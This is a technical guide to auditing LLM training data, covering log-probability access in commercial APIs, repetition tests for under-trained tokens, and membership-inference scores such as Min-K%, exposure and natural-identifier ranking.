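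A model that returns an empty field may still provide log-probabilities if the request is changed. The same survey found that a request for alternative tokens succeeded but returned no log-probabilities unless it also turned on a separate setting for them. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got an empty list whenever the request forced the answer into a fixed JSON format, but GPT-4.1 returned values for the same request. Testers should request plain text with both settings on before ruling out a model.

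Log-probabilities from a reasoning model would be of limited use even if the interface returned them, because they would depend on hidden reasoning that the tester cannot see or hold constant. A tester also cannot determine what was in GPT-6 Astra's training data by testing GPT-6 Luna, because the two models may have trained on different text.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. Preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned them until requests began to fail with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model", which a user quotes in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models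 (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that it was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but it is consistent with the error message from Google's own interface. The reply covers only the 3.X series, so a tester has to try any later model.

One user, J_Kvt, still got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the user who opened *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* lost them overnight. A tester who finds a commercial model that returns them should therefore collect all the measurements, including controls, in one session and keep the raw responses.

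Anthropic's interface for Claude returns no output probabilities. Anthropic's *Messages* lists a request setting called "topK", but it restricts which tokens the model may choose and does not return a top-k list. Anthropic also runs a layer that accepts code written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. It gives no error, so a script that doesn't check for empty fields could record the blank as a result.

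Some providers also restrict the sampling settings, which affects anyone who estimates probabilities by sampling text. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature (the setting for how random the choice of tokens is) below 1 and any top_p other than 0.99. This top_p removes the least likely tokens, which together hold about 1% of the probability, before the model chooses. Under-trained tokens would normally be among those removed, so they would almost never appear in a sample.

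### What distorts the reported numbers

Even when an interface returns log-probabilities, they may differ from the ones the model computed for the tester's text.

Rounding does the most harm where the model is nearly certain. At two decimal places, probabilities of 99.6% and 99.99% both have a log-probability of 0.00, and a passage the model predicts well may consist largely of such tokens. Rounding changes a string's average log-probability per token by at most 0.005, which matters only if the gap between the string and the controls is about that small. Some interfaces return a placeholder such as −9999 for a value they withhold. Testers have to treat it as missing, because a single one would dominate the average.

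The reported probabilities may omit special tokens. The user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI calculates these probabilities separately, hiding special tokens and masking any generated token from outside the top 20. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If an interface hid an end-of-reply marker with a probability of 30% and rescaled the rest to 100%, every other token's log-probability would rise by 0.36. The upper limit for ordinary tokens would still hold because the reported values would be too high. It would not hold for the hidden marker, which could be the most probable token despite being absent from the list.

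A chat interface wraps the tester's text in markers for the user's turn and the model's turn, so the probabilities describe how the model would begin a reply, not how it would continue the text. For example, a reply to "The cat sat on the" might begin "It looks like your sentence is incomplete". Instructing the model to continue the text exactly helps, but the instruction becomes part of the preceding text. With open weights, the tester can leave out the template. Through a chat interface, the best remedy is to use the same prompt wording around the candidate and all its controls. In scripts such as Chinese, one character may span several tokens, and the tester can't send half a character as text, so the probabilities of some tokens can't be queried.

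The same query can give slightly different numbers on different runs, because servers process many users' requests together and the order in which the hardware adds numbers affects the last digits. Repeating a sample of the queries shows how much the results vary. A change of model is a more serious problem. OpenAI regularly updates the model behind the name "chat-latest", according to its entry for 7 October 2026. Testers should use a dated version such as "gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17" where one exists, and alternate between candidates and controls so that any drift affects both.

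Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, tends to concentrate probability on a few preferred tokens. As a rough illustration, doubling every logit in the earlier four-token example raises the probability of " mat" from 66.5% to 86.7% and lowers that of " SolidGoldMagikarp" from 0.06% to 0.00007%, a factor of about 800, though the model has learned nothing new about the username. Real post-training is less uniform and can also change the order of the tokens. A low probability in an assistant model may therefore reflect a preferred style of answer more than the model corpus. If the developer has also published the base model, the version before post-training, the tester should use that instead. Otherwise, the only fair comparison is with control strings scored on the same assistant model.

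## Testing a single token by asking the model to repeat it

The repetition test prompts a model to repeat a token and measures the probability that the model gives that token as the next one. For " weather", a model with normal training on the token gives a probability close to 1. If a token was never the correct next token during training, its probability stays close to 0 even though the prompt contains it. The test needs only one token's probability after a prompt that the tester writes, so it works through some commercial interfaces as well as with open weights.

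### Why the probability stays low

Training's many small downward pushes on a token's logit make a model much worse at predicting the token if it is rare. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) compared training with and without the downward push that rare tokens get whenever a common token comes next. Perplexity on rare tokens, which is higher when a model predicts them worse, was almost ten times as high with the push as without it.

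How far an unseen token's logit falls depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns these pushes into changes to the weights. Under plain gradient descent, the push shrinks as the token becomes less probable. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proves that under a simplified rule called sign descent, the logit of a token that never appears falls by the same amount at every step, no matter how improbable the token already is. Most developers use a version of the Adam optimizer, which behaves much like sign descent on such tokens because it divides each push by the typical size of that token's recent pushes.

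That still doesn't explain why the model can't copy the token from the prompt, since language models copy very well. Components called induction heads match the current text to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever followed it. According to *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), this kind of copying would be enough to explain how models accurately predict certain tokens in contexts that hardly ever occurred in training. In those places, the token just before the predicted one had already occurred in the same text 74% of the time, compared with 47% elsewhere.

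Copying depends on the token's output vector, a list of numbers in the weights. The model turns the text so far into another list of numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies the two to get the token's logit. To copy a token, it has to produce a hidden state that fits that token's output vector better than any other. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that the output vectors of unseen tokens drift together in training, which makes such a fit very hard to achieve. For two unseen tokens $i$ and $j$, one step of gradient descent gives

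$$\lVert W_i^{\text{new}} - W_j^{\text{new}} \rVert \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert W_i - W_j \rVert$$

Here $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the output vectors, $\eta$ is the training step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero), $r$ is the maximum length of a hidden state, and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives to either token on the training data. Once $r^2p$ is below $\lambda$, the bracket is smaller than 1, so the distance between the vectors shrinks at every step.

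The proof covers plain gradient descent. Lazić and colleagues also trained small models on logic puzzles with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. Those tokens' vectors again ended up pointing in much the same direction. The same collapse occurs in Google's Gemma 3 models, among the 99 vocabulary entries that Google deliberately left unused.

Tokens with identical output vectors have identical probabilities after any text. If 100 unseen tokens had exactly the same vector, none could have a probability above 1%, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. In real models, the vectors of unseen tokens are only nearly identical, so 1% isn't a strict limit, but a prompt that names one unseen token can raise its probability only a little above the others.

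### Three prompts and a 1% threshold

Land and Bartolo use three prompts that call for the candidate as the next token. They confirm the token as under-trained if its highest probability across the three is below 1%. Using the highest value makes sense because a prompt can produce a low probability for reasons unrelated to training, such as an awkward quotation mark before the token, while a high probability after even one prompt is hard to explain without training.

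A tester with gray-box access can run the test like this:

1. **Check the prompt's tokenization.** Take a candidate from the cleaned list and confirm that the finished prompt, with its spaces and quotation marks, still contains it as a single token.
2. **Write three prompts of different kinds.** For an assistant model, a plain instruction to repeat a string exactly will do. A base model needs a pattern to continue, such as a list in which every line gives a word twice, cut off after the candidate's first appearance.
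3. **Request one token with the longest top-k list available.** Look up the candidate, or note the upper limit if it is missing.
4. **Keep the highest of the three probabilities.**
5. **Run the same prompts on controls.** Use common tokens of the same script and with the same kind of first character. With open weights, add tokens that are certainly untrained, such as Gemma's unused entries.
6. **Compare.** Confirm the candidate as under-trained if its highest probability is below 1% while the common controls are close to 100%.

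Suppose the invented username " MossOtter" has a token, and the three prompts give it probabilities of 0.001%, 0.2% and 0.03%, while common names get 95% or more. The token counts as under-trained because its highest probability is 0.2%. The gardening forum was probably in the tokenizer corpus, but this result suggests that the token was rare or absent in the model corpus. The developer may have dropped the forum or taken the vocabulary from another company.

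A short top-k list may not be enough to apply the 1% threshold. A candidate missing from the list could still have a probability as high as $1/(k+1)$, which is 17% for a list of five and 4.8% for a list of 20. This limit is much lower if the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token. But under-trained tokens often produce many scattered guesses, and then the tester may only be able to show that the candidate's probability is below 3% or 4%.

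### Checks on the test itself

With open weights, a tester can rank the whole vocabulary before sending any prompt. Land and Bartolo look for tokens whose vectors are unusually short or close to those of tokens known to be unused. Work on GPT-2 and similar models supports inferring token frequencies from the weights. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear formula that predicts the logarithm of a token's average probability from its output vector. It explains 89% of the variation in GPT-2 and 88% in GPT-J. The vectors begin to reflect the tokens' frequencies in the corpus very early in training.

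To see how much their ranking misses, Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7. Of 49,575 tokens, the test confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of those were among the 993 ranked most suspicious. Testing only the top 2% of the vocabulary would have found 92% of the under-trained tokens. These figures measure how well the ranking agrees with the repetition test, not how often tokens that the model can't repeat were rare in the training data.

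We can check that further step by comparing models that share a vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so the test does not only pick out strange-looking strings.

The total counts follow the same pattern. OLMo's vocabulary is closely related to GPT-NeoX's, but the model was trained on different text. In their main results, Land and Bartolo confirmed 178 of OLMo's 993 most suspicious tokens as under-trained (three more than in the full scan), compared with 10 in GPT-NeoX. The models also differ in size and design, but an 18-fold gap between such similar vocabularies is hard to explain without the training data. The test therefore measures something about the model corpus, not just the tokenizer corpus.

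### A scan of GPT-4 for $24.39

*AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) tested repetition in GPT-4 using only OpenAI's interface, which returned the five most probable tokens. The instruction was "Repeat user message exactly", and the user's message was a single vocabulary token. One request for each of the roughly 100,000 tokens gave a baseline. The top answer had an average probability of 97.85% and led the second by 96 percentage points, so repetition is easy for nearly every token.

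Waligóra measured how confident the model was in its answer, not how probable the candidate was. The scan flagged a token if the response met any of three conditions:

- The entropy of the five listed probabilities was above 1.0. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.
- The tokens outside the list had more than 10% between them.
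- The top token led the next one by less than 50 percentage points.

Three made-up responses show how the conditions work, with entropy in natural logarithms:

| Token to repeat | Five listed probabilities | Entropy | Outside the list | Lead | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common word | 98%, 1%, 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.1% | 97 points | no |
| A word with a tab in front | 48%, 45%, 4%, 2%, 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.5% | 3 points | yes |
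| An under-trained token | 20%, 12%, 8%, 5%, 5% | 1.08 | 50% | 8 points | yes |

The real scan flagged 1,621 tokens. Waligóra then repeated the request ten times for each token at temperature 1, ignoring differences in spaces and capital letters. This confirmed 478 tokens (29%) as anomalous. For 413 of these, most answers were wrong, and for the other 65 only some were. The remaining 1,143 were false alarms. Many resembled the tab example, where the same word with a space or in capitals took a large share of the probability. The first pass cost $19.00 and the confirmation $5.39. The whole scan took about 20 hours because of rate limits.

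When Waligóra asked GPT-4 about a short C program with a function named "atrigesimal", the model got the program's output right but replaced the function's name with five different strings, including "webElementX" and "VisualStyleBackColor". For a few tokens, such as "JSGlobalScope", the repetition request returned an empty list. A script should record this as a separate outcome, not as a pass or a probability of zero.

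In this scan, "anomalous" describes GPT-4's behaviour, and nobody has checked the 478 tokens against the training data. Waligóra found several of the strings in programming documentation for Apple's and Microsoft's platforms. He suspects that OpenAI removed some data after building the vocabulary, but writes that outsiders can't confirm this for a proprietary model.

The three conditions also miss a candidate token when the model gives 95% to a wrong token, because the response looks confident. Checking the candidate's own probability avoids this. This check would also not flag the tab token in the table, which has a probability of 48%, far above Land and Bartolo's threshold.

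A scan like this is still cheap on models that return log-probabilities. Testing a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens with three prompts per token, each with 20 input tokens and one output token, would cost about $30 at GPT-6 Sol's prices.

### Scans of newer models

Researchers have since run larger scans on open-weight models, usually with a looser definition of failure. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) supplies the start of the model's reply, up to an opening quotation mark, so that the candidate should be the next token and the model can't begin with a phrase like "Sure, the string is". A token fails only if the model's top choice is wrong under each of three different prompts.

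Their search relies on entropy, which was higher for failing tokens than for normal ones in all ten models they tested. Among the 2,000 tokens the search ranked as most suspicious, 1,839 failed in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, 1,164 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 302 in Mistral 7B. These are minimum counts, since the search stopped at 2,000 tokens. They also include tokens that would pass Land and Bartolo's rule, because a token with a probability of 30% fails this test if another token has 40%.

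Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every vocabulary entry of ten models, including several from 2026, and counted a failure whenever the reply didn't match the token exactly:

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% |
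| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% |

These shares are around 20 times the 0.4% in OLMo's full scan, probably mostly because of the method. Tang and colleagues used one prompt and read only the text of the reply, so a missing space counted as a failure. They also didn't exclude fragments and other entries that ordinary text never produces. Model size evidently affects the result too, since the two Llama models share a vocabulary and come from the same release, yet the smaller one fails on about 1,700 more tokens. The counts are useful for finding tokens that may be missing from the training data, but they don't show how many are missing.

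*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scored every token in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by how strongly its output vector takes part in the main patterns of the output layer. It marked 9,819 tokens (4.9%) as suspiciously low, using an arbitrary cutoff of two standard deviations below the average. Near the bottom is a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases. This fits the explanation that the gambling spam in OpenAI's newer vocabulary was frequent in the tokenizer corpus but rare in the model corpus. However, Miyashita didn't run a repetition test or compare the scores with training data.

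### What a low probability supports

If a token stays below 1% while its controls are close to 100%, the model rarely or never had to produce that token in training. This doesn't show that the token never occurred.

Kar's analysis gives one reason for caution. When a rare token finally appears, the upward push on its logit is large, but so is the recent average by which an Adam-type optimizer divides it. During the long gap that follows, the average shrinks and the small downward pushes count for more. For a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio between the probability the model settles on and the token's true frequency, using RMSProp, a close relative of Adam:

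$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of training steps between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory. That memory is about 20 steps long at one common setting and 1,000 at another. The ratio is 77% for $\kappa = 1$, 22% for $\kappa = 5$ and 3% for $\kappa = 10$.

Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, with a memory of 20 steps. A token that occurs 50,000 times appears about once every 50 steps, so $\kappa$ is 2.5 and the token gets only half the probability it should. In Kar's simulations with irregular gaps, the shortfall was much larger at high $\kappa$. Near $\kappa = 5$, one setting gave about 3% instead of 22%. These models are far simpler than a real language model, and the ratio describes a token's average probability, not its probability after a request to repeat it. Still, the result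 is a good reason to call a low-probability token "under-trained" instead of "absent".

The test also checks only one way of splitting the string into tokens. *MinGram* (2026) lists the rarest vocabulary entries in a large training corpus. With byte-pair encoding, they include " Palestin" (18 occurrences) and " lawsu" (17). These fragments of common words, like "es" in the toy text, are nearly always merged into a longer token. With a different kind of tokenizer, " sees" is in the vocabulary but never occurs, because the tokenizer splits the word into " see" and "s".

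GPT-4's "atrigesimal" works the same way. With a space in front, it splits into three other tokens and GPT-4 handles it normally. Tang and colleagues used this to repair failing tokens by replacing each one with other tokens that spell the same characters. Of the tokens that had failed a test of repetition, spelling or length, 85% then passed all three. Qwen3.8 27B fails on the token "rastructure" but handles "Infrastructure" without trouble.

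A rights holder whose name has an under-trained token should look up how the tokenizer splits the name without the leading space, in capitals, and after a slash or an @ sign. If one of these forms splits into several tokens, checking whether that sequence was in the training data requires a string test.

Ordinary cleaning can also remove a token without removing the documents that contained it. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) counted how often each token in a 131,072-token vocabulary occurred in its corpus before training a 120-billion-parameter model. A large group never occurred, including tokens for tabs, Windows-style line endings and the native numerals of Indian scripts. A repetition test would have flagged these tokens, but a tester would have been wrong to conclude that the corpus had no program code or no text in Indian languages. Code can use spaces instead of tabs, and much Indian-language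 text uses the digits 0 to 9. The developers changed the corpus so that the tokens did occur. If other companies do the same, newer models will have fewer under-trained tokens.

A token can be in the training data without the model ever having to predict it. Land and Bartolo's example is the start-of-text marker of Jamba, a model from AI21 Labs. Jamba saw the marker in training but gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million, probably because the marker always comes first, so the model reads it but never predicts it. Post-training could have the same effect on a word that occurs only in users' messages, if the developer trains the model to predict only the replies. If the model's weights are open, the tester can also check the token's input vector, which training changes when the model reads the token.

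A prompt can also fail for a token that appeared often in training. Land and Bartolo warn that a model may answer a request to repeat a foreign word with its translation, which lowers the probability of the word itself. A model may also repeat a word without its leading space, which causes a similar problem. According to *Stop Jostling* (2026), the downward push in training may also matter more for languages with little training text. The remedy is to write at least one prompt in the candidate's language and take the controls from that language. If ordinary Khmer words get only 20%, a Khmer name with 0.8% is much less remarkable than an English name with the same probability.

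### What a high probability supports

A probability close to 1 after a repetition prompt is good evidence that the model had to produce the token at some point in training. Lazić and colleagues found that ordinary models struggle to copy unseen tokens even in simple logic puzzles. Copying them reliably required a change to the model's design, more varied training data, and freezing or regularly resetting the token vectors.

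A model may have been trained on a token only in post-training. If the developer published both the base and assistant versions, the tester can check this by running the same prompts on each. A token that the base model repeats with 0.1% probability and the assistant with 90% probably entered the training data through post-training. Developers differ in how much their post-training changes the output layer. Miyashita found substantial changes between the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, but almost none in Gemma 2 2B.

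A high probability also doesn't show where the model saw the token. Many articles about odd tokens have mentioned " SolidGoldMagikarp" since early 2023, so a newer model could learn to repeat it without training on the counting forum. Someone who wants to show that a developer used a particular archive needs a token that occurs there and hardly anywhere else.

Most tokens will pass the test. In the full scan of OLMo, 99.6% did. The tester therefore learns little when an ordinary token passes, if the developer built the vocabulary on its own training data. A pass is more informative when the vocabulary came from another company and similar odd tokens fail. If " MossOtter" passed in such a model while dozens of other usernames from the inherited vocabulary stayed below 1%, the tester would have good reason to think the developer's own data included that name.

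## Testing a longer string by its likelihood

Most strings that people want to test, such as a full name, a password or a sentence, are several tokens long. Each token is usually common enough to pass the repetition test, and a model can also repeat whole strings that were not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, told an assistant version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 new ones, and it repeated both groups equally often. To test a string, the tester therefore has to leave it out of the prompt and measure the probability the model gives it.

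### From token probabilities to one score

For a string $x$ of $n$ tokens, the chain rule (multiplying the tokens' probabilities) and the average log-likelihood look like this:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad LL(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

Take an invented author, Tilda Brackenwell. After the words "a short story by", a model might split her name into five tokens and give them these made-up probabilities:

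| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| " Til" | 0.04% | −7.82 |
| "da" | 60% | −0.51 |
| " Br" | 1% | −4.61 |
| "acken" | 5% | −3.00 |
| "well" | 30% | −1.20 |

The log-probabilities add up to −17.14, so the name has a probability of about 1 in 28 million and an average log-likelihood of −3.43. Almost half of the total comes from " Til", which is improbable only because thousands of first names could follow "a short story by". The surname is more informative, because a model trained on many texts containing this author's name might give " Br" 40%, "acken" 90% and "well" 95%. Those probabilities would raise the average for the whole name to −1.88. To remove the effect of the first name, a tester can put "a short story by Tilda" in the prompt and score only the surname.

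### Why a high likelihood proves little

A string can have a high likelihood because the model saw it in training or because it is easy to guess. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu et al., 2018), any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher likelihood than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

An ordinary sentence such as "Thank you for your patience" might have an average log-likelihood of −0.80 in a model that was never trained on it. The invented author's name reaches only −1.88 even after the model has been trained on it many times. Any threshold low enough to classify the name as a member would also classify the ordinary sentence as one.

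### Corrections for predictable text

The older remedies adjust the score for how predictable the string is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, trace three of them to work by Nicholas Carlini and others in 2021. One compares the text with a lowercase copy of itself. Another compares the model's score with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a standard compression program, because a text that compresses badly but is easy for the model deserves suspicion. The third compares the target model $M$ with a reference model $R$, usually a smaller one:

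$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = LL_M(x) - LL_R(x)$$

If the reference model assigns "Thank you for your patience" −0.85, the difference is 0.05, so the sentence is easy for both models to predict. If the reference model assigns the author's name −3.20 and the target model assigns it −1.88, the difference is 1.32, so the name is much more likely under the target model.

The comparison works best when the reference model is about as good as the target and did not see the string. If both models trained on it, the difference shrinks. If the reference is much weaker, the difference is large for any difficult text. If the two models split the string into different numbers of tokens, the tester should compare total log-probabilities instead of averages.

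Min-K% Prob, the average over a text's least likely tokens, came later and needs no second model:

$$s_{\text{Min-K}}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

In Min-K%, $S$ contains the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, where k is often 20. The method assumes that an unseen text tends to contain more words the model gives very low probabilities than a text from the training data does. For the author's name, 20% of five tokens is a single token, " Til", and its score of −7.82 stays the same whether or not the model has learned the surname. Min-K% therefore suits paragraphs better than names.

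Min-K% can also misrank paragraphs. In an example from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, an unseen text made of common words such as "boys" and "great" scores −0.88, while a training text with words such as "erudite" and "conundrum" scores −2.94, so Min-K% wrongly ranks the unseen text as more likely to be training data. A variant called Min-K%++ measures how far each token's log-probability lies from the average over the whole vocabulary at that position, so it needs the full distribution, not just a top-k list.

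Zhang, Zhang and colleagues correct for word frequency instead. They estimate how common each token is from a public corpus, in their case about 15 gigabytes of web text, and give each token of the string the score

$$\alpha_i = -\,p_M(x_i)\,\log f(x_i), \qquad f(x_i) = \frac{\text{count}(x_i)+1}{N+|V|}$$

Here $p_M(x_i)$ is the model's probability for the token given the tokens before it, $f(x_i)$ is the token's estimated frequency, $N$ is the number of tokens in the public corpus and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The added 1 keeps the frequency of an unseen token above zero. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 30% each, one that makes up 1% of ordinary text scores 1.38, and one that makes up one in a million tokens scores 4.14. The final score averages these values over the first appearance of each token, because a token is easier to predict once it has already appeared.

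The method also caps each token's score, at 0.01 in two of the three benchmarks. At that cap, a rare token reaches the maximum score at a probability of about 0.07% and a common one at about 0.2%. The string's score then mostly counts the tokens to which the model gave more than a very small probability, and token frequencies have little effect.

| Score | GPT-3, books | Baichuan-13B, patents | Qwen1.5-14B, patents |
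|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 63.5% | 60.8% | 59.9% |
| Small reference model | not tested | 65.7% | 56.5% |
| Min-K% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| Min-K%++ | not tested | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| Frequency correction | 72.5% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

The figures are AUCs from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. They probably overstate how well every method works, because the members and non-members come from different years and a test can partly succeed by telling old text from new. Even so, the best method found only a third of the GPT-3 books at a false positive rate of 5%. A bigger problem for someone with a single text is that they can't interpret a score of, say, 0.008 without knowing what an unseen text of the same kind would score.

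### Ranking the string among controls

If a candidate string was drawn at random from a known set, the other strings in the set are ideal controls. Using this idea, Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence, "The random number is 281265017", to 5 megabytes of financial news, trained a small model on the combined text, and scored all one billion nine-digit numbers in the same sentence. The inserted number was the most probable, at 14.63 bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability). The runner-up, 281265117, was at 18.56 bits, which makes it about 15 times less probable.

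They express the rank as **exposure**:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of possible strings, and the most probable string has rank 1. That string gets the maximum exposure, which is about 30 in a set of a billion strings but 7 in a set of 128, so an exposure can only be interpreted alongside the size of the set. An unseen random string has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching an exposure of 7, and the chance halves with each additional unit, to 1 in 1,024 at an exposure of 10.

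The tester can score a random sample of strings, rather than all billion, to estimate the share that score at least as well as the candidate. The sample has to be random because the runners-up in the experiment were all near-copies of the inserted number. Controls made by changing one digit of the candidate would share some of its advantage, so the test could miss a string that was in the training data.

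Ranking strings by likelihood can detect memorization that doesn't appear in the model's output. In the same experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who asked for the most likely continuation would not have got the inserted number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) adds secret codes to the examples used to fine-tune a model. It still uses exposure because likelihoods can show slight memorization when the generated text shows none.

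A string's exposure depends heavily on how often it occurs and how much other text is in the training data. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a sentence inserted four times reached the maximum exposure. In Google's Smart Compose, an email autocompletion model trained on a billion sequences, Carlini, Liu and colleagues found no sign of strings that occurred once, and strings inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

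Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, prove that this design has a known false positive rate. Suppose a news site attaches a random nine-digit number to an article, and the tester declares the number a member if it ranks among the top $k$ of all possible numbers. Whatever the model is like, only $k$ numbers can be in the top $k$. If the site chose the number at random and the model never trained on it, its chance of being one of them is at most

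$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possibilities. The randomness comes from the choice of the number, so the tester doesn't need to know how the model was trained or to train another one without the article.

The proof holds only if the site drew the number at random and publishing it did not change other text that the model trained on. A number hidden in a page's code meets the second condition, since hardly anyone will read or quote it.

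When a tester has only $N$ sampled controls, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use this formula for the p-value, the chance that an unseen string would rank at least as high as the candidate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If two of 99 controls beat the candidate, the p-value is 3%. If none does, the p-value is 1%, the lowest that 99 controls can give. A p-value of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 200 strings at the 1% level should expect about two false alarms.

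*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposes that rights holders prepare for this kind of test by adding one random string to every document in a collection before publishing it. They can later compare a model's score for that string with its scores for other random strings. In the paper's small models, trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents helped little further, but lengthening the string continued to help because a longer string's average score varies less by chance. The method cannot test documents that are already online without a mark.

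### Hashes and other natural identifiers

Some published text already contains strings that look random, such as hashes, which are fingerprints that programs compute from files. A common type, MD5, has 32 characters. Code repositories and programming forums contain many hashes. Wei and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes from the forum network StackExchange and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times in BLOOM's training data.

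Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general test. Their natural identifiers include hashes, cryptocurrency addresses, shortened web links and the long random numbers in some Java programs. Anyone can generate more strings of each kind, so the supply of controls is unlimited. The test has five steps:

1. Search the dataset for identifiers and discard any that are not really random. A "hash" that contains 0123456789 is probably a placeholder.
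2. For each identifier, generate 127 others with the same length, format and letter case.
3. Put each one into the same surrounding text, up to 256 tokens in total. For example, an MD5 hash in Rossi and colleagues' data is the name of an image file on a page about a children's party, and only the file name changes.
4. Score all 128 versions and note the rank of the real one.
5. Repeat this for many identifiers and check whether the ranks are spread evenly from 1 to 128, as they would be if the model had never seen any of them.

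They tried this on Pythia-12B, an open model trained on The Pile. Parts of The Pile were held back from training, which provides identifiers that the model has not seen. The table gives the AUC for telling real identifiers from generated ones by likelihood alone:

| Source of the identifiers | In the training data | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| All of The Pile | 58.6% | 50.3% |
| GitHub | 71.8% | 51.1% |
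| StackExchange | 50.3% | 50.9% |

The values for held-back data are close to 50%, so the generated strings are fair controls. The signal in the training data comes mostly from GitHub and the technology forum Hacker News (60.5%). GitHub probably scores high because programmers copy files between projects, so the same hashes occur many times.

The signal is too weak to test a single identifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, the plain likelihood test finds 1.9% of the GitHub identifiers. More complicated scores don't consistently help. Across the whole Pile, Min-K% reaches 57.6% and Min-K%++ 56.9%, both below plain likelihood, although Min-K%++ does better on Hacker News (69.7%). Most of these scores were designed to correct for differences in difficulty between texts, which matched controls have already removed.

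Rossi and colleagues therefore test identifiers in groups of 100. They train a classifier on several likelihood scores at once, use it to rank each real identifier among its 127 controls, and test whether the ranks depart from an even spread. For three Pythia models and OLMo, all 31 tests on training sets gave p-values below 0.01. The seven p-values for data outside the training sets ranged from 0.066 to 0.96, so there were no false positives.

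Seven tests are too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. Even if they were independent, a method that gave false alarms a third of the time could, by luck, give none in all seven. The random draw is the reason to trust the method, and the seven results are mainly a check that Rossi and colleagues implemented it properly.

The StackExchange result is harder to explain, because the p-value for 100 identifiers was 0.0001 although the plain likelihood score for the same source was no better than guessing. With 100 identifiers, chance moves the average rank by about 3 percentage points, so an advantage of 0.3 points would be too small to detect. The classifier must be using a pattern in the combined scores that the likelihood alone doesn't capture. The held-back data suggest that this pattern comes from training, but a simpler test would be easier to defend.

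A tester can get one by counting first places. A real identifier that the model has never seen has a 1 in 128 chance of beating all 127 controls. For 100 different identifiers, the expected number of first places is 0.78, and the chance of getting at least a given number is:

| First places out of 100 | Chance if the model saw none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 54% |
| 2 or more | 18% |
| 3 or more | 4.4% |
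| 4 or more | 0.8% |
| 5 or more | 0.12% |
| 6 or more | 0.014% |

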